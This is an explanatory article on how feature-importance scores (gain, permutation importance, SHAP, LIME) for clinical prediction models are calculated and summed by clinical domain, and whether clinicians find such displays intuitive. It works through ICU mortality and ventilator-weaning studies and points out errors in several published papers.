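# Cumulative feature-importance explanations of clinical prediction models, and whether clinicians find them intuitive

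## Clinical prediction models and what it means to explain one

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome from recorded data. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as death in hospital. Clinicians use the estimate to help decide whether to order more tests, watch a patient more closely or start a treatment. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, puts the number of new models at thousands a year. Some models use a short list of risk factors, while others use hundreds of measurements from a hospital's electronic records.

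A model with hundreds of inputs is hard to explain to the physician who is supposed to use it. One approach scores how much each input matters, then adds up the scores within each clinical domain. A domain is a group of inputs that clinicians think of together, such as ventilator settings, fluids or laboratory results, and the sum of its scores is its cumulative feature importance. The physician then sees a handful of familiar headings instead of hundreds of variable names. Whether physicians find this intuitive depends partly on what "intuitive" means, and partly on what the model does and what the scores measure.

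### An intensive-care example

Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, used the records of 51,598 adults from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. They took six routine vital signs: heart rate, respiratory rate, body temperature and three measures of blood pressure. For each, they computed the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value over the first 24 hours, giving 36 numbers per patient. Age, age squared, sex and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) bring the total to about 40 inputs, called features. The output is the probability that a patient who has survived the first 24 hours will die before leaving the hospital. About one in ten of these patients died in the hospital.

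A boosted-tree model scored highest of the five that Karim and colleagues compared. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the mean respiratory rate is above some cut-off, and each path ends in a number that raises or lowers the estimated risk. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To make a prediction, the software runs the patient's data through every tree, adds up the numbers and converts the total into a probability. Karim and colleagues used 300 trees, each at most five questions deep.

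They report an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.803 for this model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the AUC using pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the share of all such pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had the outcome. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so the mortality model ranks about four in five pairs correctly.

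The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even the patients at highest risk would then appear nearly safe. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is a separate property, and no AUC, however high, is enough by itself to show that a model is useful. Usefulness also depends a good deal on the predicted risk at which doctors choose to act. Of the 1,068 patients in the test data who died, the mortality model would identify 97 (9%) if doctors acted only on predicted risks of 50% or more. At a threshold of 10%, it would identify 73% of them, but fewer than one in four of the patients it flagged would die.

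A doctor would learn little from reading the model's trees. A tree five questions deep can hold 31 questions, so 300 trees can hold 9,300. Each question is simple, but the same feature appears in many trees with different cut-offs, and what a fast heart rate does to the risk in any one tree depends on the answers to the questions above it. Logistic regression, the traditional alternative, is easier to read because it gives each feature one fixed weight, but it performed worse on the same patients, with an AUC of only 0.728.

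### Attribution, and two ways for it to be good

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes an explanation of such a model as a simplified account of how its inputs affect its output. The paper lists boosted trees among the model types that clinicians find hard to interpret. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its part in the model's output or accuracy. These methods include gain, permutation importance, SHAP and LIME, which do not all measure the same thing.

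A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all patients. For the mortality model, Karim and colleagues used SHAP to score mean respiratory rate at 0.35, age at 0.27 and the first recorded respiratory rate at 0.18. The two respiratory scores add up to 0.53, about twice the score for age. This sum is a small example of cumulative feature importance. A local explanation explains the prediction for one patient. In a made-up case from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 15%. The explanation attributes the difference of five percentage points to age (+2), blood pressure (+4) and current medication (−1).

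Clinicians ask for both global and local explanations. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about a model that warns of deteriorating patients, one physician wanted to know how many of the nurses' past notes the software uses, which is a global question. A nurse asked the local question of which piece of information had made the software rate a particular patient as unstable.

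An explanation can be good in two different ways. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician already believes. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) uses the term "fidelity" for faithfulness and divides it into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough to work out the model's output).

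A faithful explanation may not look sensible to a doctor when the model has a fault, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2015, in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but it made the model dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment. A faithful explanation of that model would list asthma as a factor lowering the risk, which any doctor would find absurd. An explanation that left asthma out would look more sensible but would hide the fault.

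Clinicians can mostly judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because they cannot independently check what the model computes. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because it fitted their own "ground truth". Another senior doctor said a plausible explanation would be a reason to rethink. Both reactions are reasonable, but neither tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

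### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024), published in *Critical Care*, sets out the arguments for and against explainability. The most immediate reason to explain a prediction is that a doctor wants to check it before acting on it. The 21 critical-care providers in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* saw verification as a main use for explanations of a model that predicts deaths in paediatric intensive care. They found the model more credible when its predictions agreed with clinical knowledge and less credible when its risk factors were counterintuitive.

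A doctor also has to justify decisions to colleagues, patients and sometimes courts, and Abgrall and colleagues ask how anyone can take responsibility for a decision that rests on a model they do not fully understand. HIV clinicians raised the same need in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. Legal support for this argument is limited. Scholars disagree about whether European data protection law creates a right to an explanation, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output but does not set a specific level of explainability.

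Prediction models can also make errors because of the variables they rely on. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables, with no prior selection. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. If the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could go wrong without warning. They also describe models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays that relied on features such as the letter "R" marking the right side of the film.

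In both examples, researchers found the faults by examining the model as a whole. This shows that explanations help the people who build and audit models, but not that a doctor looking at the explanation for one patient would catch the same faults. Some critics accept explanations for auditing but reject them for individual cases, arguing that users have only their intuition to tell them whether an explanation of a single case makes sense. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that this objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In patient records, a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it ought to matter. This seems right, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model.

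Abgrall and colleagues give another reason, that explanations make predictions easier to act on by directing attention to factors a doctor can change, but it is the weakest of the set.

A factor can raise the model's output even if treating it would not lower the patient's risk. For example, a priest's visit may predict death, but nobody would expect preventing the visit to prolong the patient's life.

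The opposing view is that tested accuracy matters more. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Alex John London. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts his argument that physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody can yet explain why lithium stabilises mood. On this view, good trials should be enough to justify a model, as they are for a drug. London adds that any preference for a less accurate model harms patients' health. Abgrall and colleagues give an example from the operating theatre, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts falls in blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave and has no straightforward physiological rationale. They also note that doctors often cannot fully explain their own decisions about whom to admit to intensive care.

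A common reply is that drug trial results carry over from one hospital to the next more reliably than tests of a model do. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed specialists during training. In a Thai hospital with poor lighting, many of the images were ungradable. An explanation would not have solved this problem, so the case is a better argument for testing models where doctors will use them than for explaining them. Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between testing and explaining. They argue that developers should test every model thoroughly and can then ask separately whether it needs explaining. They add that explanations could weed out implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

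*To explain or not to explain?* describes a third camp, which wants explanations but does not trust those that a separate method produces for an opaque model. This camp would use models that people can read directly. Abgrall and colleagues report that such models often perform almost as well on structured clinical data. In the mortality study, however, the AUC of logistic regression was 0.074 lower than that of boosted trees, though logistic regression is only one of the readable models that Karim and colleagues could have tried.

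*Explainable Machine Learning to Predict Successful Weaning*, a study from central Taiwan of patients on prolonged ventilation, explains its model on the grounds that physicians tend to act only once they understand the rationale. Interviews only partly support this. For *Building a house without foundations?*, McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) interviewed 59 intensive-care professionals in 24 countries. Some called explanations essential, but most cared far more about evidence that a system was safe and helpful. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians also had no particular wish to know how the software reached its answer, provided that high accuracy was guaranteed.

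That proviso is a large one, since no model comes with such a guarantee. One physician in the study by McLennan and colleagues, trained in anaesthesia, was content with black boxes but needed to know when one might be giving wrong information. A central question in the dispute is whether explanations help doctors tell bad predictions from good ones, which would make them worth having even for a well-tested model, or do harm by making doctors more confident in both. Abgrall and colleagues suspect they do harm. They write that people using models that highlight explainability seem less able to spot major errors, although the work they cite on this comes from computing research rather than from hospital wards. Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among 34 publications on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend over time. They conclude that the case against black boxes is compelling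 when the software decides alone, and much less so when a clinician remains in charge.

### Four meanings of "intuitive"

Studies that call an explanation intuitive may have measured very different things. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn against letting evidence for one property of an explanation stand in for another. For displays of feature importance, at least four claims need separating:

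1. Clinicians like the display. They rate it highly or prefer it to an alternative.
2. Clinicians say that they understand it.
3. Clinicians answer questions about it correctly, when someone checks their answers against what the display actually means.
4. Clinicians make better decisions with it than without it.

Suppose a physician sees a bar chart for the mortality model with breathing at 0.53 and age at 0.27. She may like the chart because it is short and uses words from her own work. She may also sincerely say she understands it, while wrongly taking it to mean that breathing accounts for 53% of the risk of death, or that fast breathing has raised her patient's risk. The figures are averages over thousands of patients, with the plus and minus signs removed, so they don't show whether breathing raised or lowered this patient's predicted risk. A simple comprehension question would reveal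 the mistake, which a satisfaction questionnaire would miss.

Reading the chart correctly does not guarantee a better decision, because a physician might still follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, Stan and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with and without it while keeping the model's predictions the same, so that the effect of the explanation can be separated from the effect of the prediction. They also recommend recording whether clinicians detect errors and reject bad advice, and how much time they need.

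Few developers of prediction models thoroughly validate their explanations with clinicians. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that none of the kidney-disease studies using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had done so comprehensively, and that such studies generally did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

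## How a single feature is scored

The total for a clinical domain depends on the method used to score each feature. Gain measures how much a feature helped the model fit its training data, while permutation importance measures how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy. SHAP and LIME each explain a single prediction.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares scoring methods using two very small models. Both estimate the risk of a disease, in points, from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. Model A predicts 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, so it predicts 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. Patients are split equally among those with both symptoms, only a fever, only a cough and neither, so the average prediction is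 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B. A sound score should rate fever and cough equally in Model A, where they play identical parts, and rate cough higher in Model B, where it matters more.

### Gain

A decision tree grows one question, or split, at a time. Each split divides a group of training patients in two. The software chooses the feature and cut-off that most reduce the training loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from what happened to the patients. That reduction is the gain of the split. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give the formula behind a widely used program for boosted trees:

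gain = ½ × [G₁² ÷ (H₁ + λ) + G₂² ÷ (H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)² ÷ (H₁ + H₂ + λ)] − γ

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the two groups the split creates. In a model that predicts death with the usual loss function, each patient has a current predicted probability of death, p, and an outcome, y, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. G is the sum of p − y over the patients in a group, and H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the same patients. The developer sets λ and γ, two penalties that discourage complicated trees.

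Suppose a group has ten patients, five of whom died, and the model currently gives each a 50% risk of death. Splitting the group by respiratory rate gives five fast breathers, four of whom died, and five slow breathers, one of whom died. G is then −1.5 for the fast group and +1.5 for the slow group, and H is 1.25 for each. With λ at 1 and γ at 0, the gain is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0) = 1. A cut-off with the same death rate on both sides would have a gain of zero.

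Gain measures the reduction in training loss, summed over patients, so a model trained on twice as many patients will have roughly twice the gain at a similar split. It is calculated only from patients in the training data, so a feature's gain also increases when the feature helps the model memorise chance patterns in that data.

A feature usually appears in many splits, and there are two ways to combine its gains. Average gain is their mean over the splits that use the feature, and total gain is their sum. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has only two features. Heart rate appears in 100 splits with a gain of 1 each, and mechanical ventilation (yes or no) appears in one split with a gain of 10. Ventilation ranks first by average gain (10 versus 1), but heart rate ranks first by total gain (100 versus 10).

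| Measure and its name in XGBoost | Heart rate | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of splits ("weight" in Python) | 100 | 1 |
| Average gain ("gain" in Python) | 1 | 10 |
| Total gain ("total_gain" in Python) | 100 | 10 |
| Share of total gain ("Gain" in R) | 91% | 9% |

Ventilation is ten times as important as heart rate by average gain, but only a tenth as important by total gain. The two measures are easy to confuse because both are called "gain". In XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, "gain" means the average, but in XGBoost's *Feature importance*, the manual page for the R version, "Gain" is a share of the total. Lundberg and colleagues also use the word for the total. The defaults differ too. One Python function returns the number of splits unless the user asks for something else, while an older edition of XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists "gain" as the default for another function.

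Total gain is closer to what most readers will understand by importance, since it adds up the reduction in loss from every split on a feature. Average gain shows how much a typical split on the feature reduces the loss, which can be useful to know but is a poor basis for ranking. If a paper reports "gain" without specifying total or average, the order of its features is open to doubt.

Even total gain has a defect, which Lundberg and colleagues call inconsistency. A feature's score can go down when the model changes to rely on it more. The fever and cough models show how this happens, assuming that the loss is the mean squared error and the outcomes match the predictions exactly. In Model A, the tree splits on fever first, which reduces the loss from 1,200 to 800, and then on cough, which reduces it from 800 to 0. Fever therefore scores 400 and cough 800, although the two are interchangeable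 in the model. In Model B, cough is more informative, so the tree splits on it first. This reduces the loss from 1,425 to 800, and the split on fever reduces it from 800 to 0. Cough's score falls to 625, below fever's 800, even though Model B relies on cough more than Model A does.

This happens because gain depends on the order of the questions, which can be close to arbitrary. MathWorks' *predictorImportance*, a help page for the MATLAB software, gives an example using a well-known set of flower measurements. When the tree was grown again with only the order of the data's columns changed, the importance of the top-ranked of the four measurements fell from 0.0907 to 0.0074, while another's rose from 0.0682 to 0.1515 and became the highest. According to the page, the standard tree-growing method is also more likely to split on continuous measurements than on variables with few categories.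 A laboratory value therefore has more chances to collect gain than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### Permutation importance

To calculate a feature's permutation importance, the analyst first measures a trained model's accuracy on patients whose outcomes are known, preferably patients the model has not seen. The analyst then shuffles that feature's values among the patients and measures the accuracy again, without retraining the model. If the feature is respiratory rate, for example, each patient gets another patient's respiratory rate but keeps their own values for every other feature. The feature's importance is the drop in accuracy.

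A feature's importance is expressed in the same unit as the accuracy measure. For example, if shuffling the mean respiratory rate reduced a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.78, that feature's importance would be 0.02. Different accuracy measures can produce different feature rankings, so a report needs to name its measure.

Some software then rescales the scores. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* describes a version for random forests, which are collections of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the patients. The software shuffles a feature's values among the patients left out of a tree's sample and records how much the average margin in favour of the correct answer falls. It then divides every score by the highest one, so the top feature always scores 100%, even if losing it would barely affect the model.

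Permutation importance gives sensible results for the two small models. If a shuffled value is equally likely to be yes or no, shuffling either feature in Model A raises the mean squared error by 1,600. In Model B, the increase is 1,600 for fever and 2,050 for cough.

Because the score measures accuracy, it can miss a feature that changes predictions without improving them. Suppose a model has picked up a chance pattern involving the day of admission. The day changes the predictions doctors see but makes them no more accurate for new patients, so shuffling it barely changes accuracy and its importance is near zero. Shuffling also creates implausible patients when features are related, which can distort the scores.

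### SHAP values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction as the payoff.

In Model A, the average prediction is 20, and the prediction for a patient with both fever and cough is 80. The 60-point difference is divided between the two features. Someone who knew nothing about the patient would predict the average, 20. After learning of the fever, they would predict 40, because half the patients with a fever also have a cough and get 80, while the other half get 0. After learning of the cough as well, they would predict 80. In this order, fever adds 20 points and cough adds 40. If they learned of the cough first,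 cough would add 20 and fever 40. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 30 points for each.

With more than two features, the same idea gives this formula for feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. (The exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) With two features, the possible sets are the empty set and the other feature, and each has a weight of ½. For the fever patient in Model A:

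φ(fever) = ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 30

In Model B, the same calculation gives 30 to fever and 35 to cough. These add up to 65, the difference between the patient's prediction of 90 and the average of 25.

That last property is the most important one for adding scores within a domain. *A Unified Approach* calls it local accuracy, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that game theorists call it additivity. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses "additivity" for a different rule: if two games are added, a player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two. This second rule is useful for boosted trees because their raw output is a sum over trees, so software can calculate a feature's SHAP value in each of 300 trees and add the results.

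Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy, consistency (which gain lacks), and a score of zero for any feature missing from the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to define v(S), the prediction with some features unknown, and that different definitions give different SHAP values for the same patient.

The equal split in Model A also seems natural to people. Lundberg and colleagues showed its tree to 34 people recruited through an online marketplace and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was 30 each. Fewer gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough. This modestly supports the claim that SHAP matches human intuition. The researchers did not choose participants for expertise in machine learning, and agreeing about a tree with two questions is much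 easier than making sense of 40 scores from 300 trees.

A SHAP value can hide an interaction between two features. In Model A, neither fever nor cough alone raises the output above zero, yet each gets 30 points, as if it had acted by itself. Lundberg and colleagues offer a finer breakdown, SHAP interaction values, which here assigns 20 points to fever, 20 to cough and 20 to the combination. SHAP values do include interactions, but they divide them among the features, so the reader can't see them. This description is more accurate than the limitation Padmanabhan and colleagues list, which is that SHAP assumes features contribute independently.

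Calculating the formula directly is rarely practical. Forty features, for example, form about a trillion possible sets. For tree-based models, Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut that follows all the sets down the branches at once. With it, a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain.

A SHAP value has the same unit as the model's output, which for a risk model can be either of two units. One is probability. Padmanabhan and colleagues show a heart-disease patient whose SHAP values add up to −0.19 on this scale, which puts the patient's predicted risk 19 percentage points below the average. They describe this as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct because the average in their data is about 53%, but a reader could easily confuse them.

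The other possibility is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. XGBoost's SHAP values add up to the model's raw output before it is converted into a probability, and for a yes-or-no outcome that output is in log-odds. The score of 0.35 that Karim and colleagues gave to mean respiratory rate in their mortality model is almost certainly in log-odds too, because a typical shift of 35 percentage points would make little sense when only about one patient in ten dies. A shift of +0.35 in log-odds raises a risk of 10% to about 14% and a risk of 50% to about 59%, so the same SHAP value means a different change in risk for different patients.

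SHAP values take no account of the patient's outcome. When a prediction is badly wrong, they still add up to it exactly.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains one prediction, by fitting a simpler model that approximates the original near that prediction. In Lundberg and Lee's description, the software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, keeping some features and replacing others with a neutral value. It runs every copy through the original model, then fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real patient and using a penalty to keep the equation short. The equation's coefficients are the scores. For a risk model that outputs probabilities, a feature's coefficient is the change in predicted probability that goes with having the patient's real value instead of the neutral one.

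The fever and cough patient in Model A shows how LIME differs from SHAP. The model predicts 80 with both features known, 40 with either one unknown and 20 with both unknown. Suppose the analyst gives the complete record a weight of 1, the two copies with one unknown feature ½ each and the copy with both unknown ¼, and leaves out the penalty. The best-fitting equation then starts at about 11 and adds about 33 for each feature. It gives this patient about 78, compared with the model's 80. With equal weights, the equation would start at 15 and add 30 for each feature, giving 75.

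The method does not determine which weights are right. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's usual choices heuristic and show that they can break local accuracy or consistency. They also derived the one set of weights that makes the same regression, with no penalty, give Shapley values. These weights force the equation to match the average prediction and the patient's own prediction exactly. Without this constraint, LIME's scores are an approximation whose total may not match the prediction, which makes them less suitable for adding up by domain. They can also vary between runs because the software samples the copies at random.

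Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend LIME for large datasets with many features, where standard SHAP is too slow and LIME is often more efficient. This advice hardly applies to tree models, because SHAP has a fast method for them.

### From one patient to all patients

Many of the charts in clinical papers are global. The usual way to get there from local SHAP values is to calculate a feature's SHAP value for every patient, drop the minus signs and take the mean. In Model B, this works out as follows:

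| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value, fever | SHAP value, cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 90 | +30 | +35 |
| Cough only | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −35 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| Mean of absolute values | | 20 | 25 |

Cough scores higher than fever, as it should, whereas in Model A the two tie at 20. Dropping the signs is necessary because the plain average of each column is zero, but the score then no longer shows the direction of the effect. Body temperature, for example, could get the same score whether only high values raised the risk or both high and low values did.

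The mean absolute SHAP value also understates features that strongly affect the predictions for a few patients. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with unrelated features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose a rare diagnosis, present in one patient in 100, adds 40 points to the predicted risk. Its SHAP value is +39.6 for a patient who has it and −0.4 for everyone else, so the mean of the absolute values is 0.79. Suppose also that being male adds 2 points and that half the patients are men. Every patient's SHAP value for sex is then +1 or −1, and the mean of the absolute values is 1. Sex therefore ranks above the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis has 20 times the effect, and a chart of the top features may omit the diagnosis.

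A global score therefore depends on both the model and the patients used to calculate it. In a specialist unit where half the patients had the rare diagnosis, the diagnosis would score 20 instead of 0.79 for the same model. When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, the published importance chart may not apply to its own patients.

### Mix-ups in published papers

Clinical papers sometimes confuse these scores. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained tree models on a US national survey to identify people who had ever misused prescription opioids. They write in the methods section that they used a "permutation-based importance measure", but in the next sentence they define it as the total reduction in the splitting criterion across all the trees, which is a form of total gain. They call the ranking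 permutation-based again in the results section.

Washton and Toma name the MATLAB function predictorImportance, which shows which measure they calculated. For a single tree, this function adds up the reductions in risk at the splits on each feature and divides by the number of splits in the tree. For a collection of trees, it sums those results, according to MathWorks. It does not shuffle any values. MATLAB has a separate function for shuffling, which MathWorks demonstrates on cases, such as patients, left out of each tree's training sample.

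Lifetime alcohol use ranks first, with a relative importance of 1.00, and lifetime heroin use ranks second, with 0.75. These figures describe how the trees fitted their training data, but the mistaken label would lead a reader to conclude that scrambling the heroin answers reduces the model's accuracy by three-quarters as much as scrambling the alcohol answers. True permutation importance might have ranked the features differently.

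Lei, Feng and colleagues (2024) make a different error in *Establishment and validation of an artificial intelligence web application*, a paper on deaths after hip-fracture surgery. They write that SHAP values "span from −1 to 1", with −1 denoting a negative contribution and 1 a positive one. SHAP values have no such fixed scale. Their best model was a form of XGBoost, and XGBoost's own SHAP values are in log-odds, which can go beyond 1 in either direction. On the probability scale, SHAP values do stay between −1 and 1, but a value of −1 would mean that one feature had lowered the predicted risk by 100 percentage points. Their website shows doctors each feature's contribution for a given patient, so the misunderstanding could spread to its users.

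Even teaching material can blur the difference. In a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a larger reduction in impurity (the quantity that many trees reduce at each split) as an "increase in model accuracy". At most, that is true of the training data. These cases do not show how common such errors are, but the first two were published in clinical journals, where few readers could spot them.

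## How scores are added up by clinical domain

A domain's cumulative feature importance depends on which kind of score the developer adds up, how many features they leave out, where they draw the boundaries between domains, and how many features they include in each domain.

### Two studies from Taichung

The clearest examples come from Taichung Veterans General Hospital, a referral hospital with about 1,500 beds in central Taiwan. *Explainable Machine Learning to Predict Successful Weaning*, published in 2021, covers 963 patients on prolonged ventilation (more than 21 days). The hospital had moved them to a 12-bed unit for a first attempt at weaning them off the ventilator. The model predicts whether weaning will succeed, defined as five days in a row off the ventilator. Weaning succeeded in 56% of the patients.

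The model has 300 features. Many are weekly averages, so one measurement can enter as a separate feature for each week. The researchers sorted the features into five domains:

- ventilation, such as oxygen concentration and peak airway pressure
- fluids, such as feeding amount and urine output
- physiology, which covers blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and glucose
- laboratory results, such as albumin, blood counts and kidney tests
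- other, which includes chronic illnesses, medications and APACHE II, a standard score for how ill an intensive-care patient is.

They then added up the scores of the 30 highest-scoring features by domain. Their stated purpose was to give physicians "an intuitive understanding of the model".

*Explainable machine learning to predict long-term mortality in critically ill ventilated patients* (Chan, Pai and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to 6,994 patients from the hospital's intensive care units. Its models use 160 features from the first week to predict death within 30 days, 90 days and one year. Within the year, 34.4% of the patients died. For the one-year model, Chan and colleagues added up the scores of the top 25 features.

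| Domain | Weaning (top 30 of 300 features) | One-year mortality (top 25 of 160 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 0.310 | 0.126 |
| Fluids | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Physiology | 0.265 | 0.335 |
| Laboratory | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| Other, including APACHE II | 0.04 | – |
| APACHE II alone | – | 0.147 |
| Sum | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Chan and colleagues write that their displays "should provide intuitive explanations" to the physician, but neither paper reports testing this with physicians. The authors include staff of the hospital's critical-care department, and Chan and colleagues chose the domains to follow the clinical workflow, so the headings presumably make sense to at least some clinicians. That is a reason to expect the display to work, but it doesn't show whether other physicians would read the numbers correctly.

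In a third study from the same hospital, *Explainable machine learning approach to predict extubation in critically ill ventilated patients*, Pai, Su and colleagues (2022) used 5,940 patients' records to predict whether doctors would remove the breathing tube the next day. They too conclude that their displays "should give intuitive explanations", again without reporting a test of this. The three papers share several authors, so they represent the opinion of one group.

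All three studies give domain totals only for the model as a whole and use charts of individual features to explain a single patient's prediction. In the weaning study, one patient had a predicted success chance of only 20%, and the chart lists high peak airway pressure and low systolic blood pressure among the reasons. The chart does not show how much ventilation counted for this patient compared with fluids or laboratory results, although the domain display makes that comparison for the whole model.

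### What 0.310 means

Both studies add up average gain, the mean reduction in training loss per split. Adding averages does not give a share of the total reduction, so 0.310 beside "ventilation" does not mean that ventilation accounts for 31% of what the model does, though a physician may well read it that way.

Suppose the fluid domain has one feature, used in 60 splits with a gain of 1 each. The physiology domain has six features, each used in 10 splits, also with a gain of 1 each. Both domains reduce the loss by 60, so they tie on total gain. By average gain, every feature scores 1, so the fluid domain gets a total of 1 and the physiology domain gets 6. Physiology looks six times as important only because its splits are spread over more features. This could easily happen in the weaning model, where a measurement repeated over six weeks counts as six features.

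Reporting several importance measures would show whether the choice of measure matters. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* ranks a model's top 30 features by total gain, by average gain and by number of splits. Features derived from kidney function and from NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, rank highest on all three, so the main finding for that model does not depend on which one is used. The Taichung papers give domain totals for average gain only, so their readers cannot make the same check.

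The totals in each Taichung study add up to almost exactly 1, although the display leaves out most of the features. This suggests that the researchers rescaled the scores so that the displayed features alone add up to 1, though neither methods section describes this step. The 270 hidden features of the weaning model seem unlikely to share only what is left after rounding, because the average hidden feature would then have to score hundreds or thousands of times lower than the average displayed one. With average gain, a single useful split is enough to give a feature a respectable score. Instead of rescaling the scores, the researchers may have retrained the model on the top features before scoring them.

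If the scores were rescaled, each total is a share of the displayed scores only. For example, if the 30 displayed features made up 60% of the full sum, ventilation's share of the full sum would be 0.186 plus the share from any ventilation features not displayed.

Leaving out low-ranking features can also change which domain has the highest total. Suppose a model has 10 ventilation features that score 2 each and 100 laboratory features that score 0.3 each. Laboratory results have the larger total, 30 against 20, but in a chart of the top 10 features, ventilation would have the entire score. Cutting the list favours domains with a few strong features over domains with many weak ones. To show the effect, a developer could print each domain's total over all features beside its total over the displayed ones.

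Rescaling also makes models harder to compare. Chan and colleagues found that ventilation's total was smaller in the models that looked further ahead. They argue that this fits clinical experience, because a patient's breathing mostly affects the short-term outcome. This may be right, but a domain's share can also fall because other domains' scores rise or because different features make the top 25. Within the laboratory domain, Chan and colleagues report that lactate and platelet count were associated with short-term mortality, while haemoglobin and albumin were associated with long-term mortality. This difference is arguably more useful to a doctor than the domain totals, which cannot show it.

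### Where one domain ends and the next begins

In the mortality study, APACHE II is a domain of its own, with a total of 0.147. APACHE II is calculated from a patient's age, chronic illnesses and 12 physiological measurements, including temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and several blood tests. Much of what it contributes to the model is therefore information about physiology and laboratory results, even though it is counted as a separate domain.

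A reader cannot work out how much of the 0.147 belongs to each. If all of it went to physiology, that domain's total would rise from 0.335 to 0.482, nearly half of the displayed importance. APACHE II is a major domain in this model, but the weaning study puts it under "other", which totals only 0.04 and also includes chronic illnesses and medications.

Domains with the same name can contain different measurements. In the weaning study, physiology covers five kinds of measurement and totals 0.265. In the extubation study, it contains only heart rate and totals 0.045. The difference is therefore weak evidence that physiology matters less for extubation than for weaning. Pai and colleagues also made consciousness a separate domain in the extubation study, where it ranked second with 0.284, between fluid balance (0.425) and ventilation (0.232).

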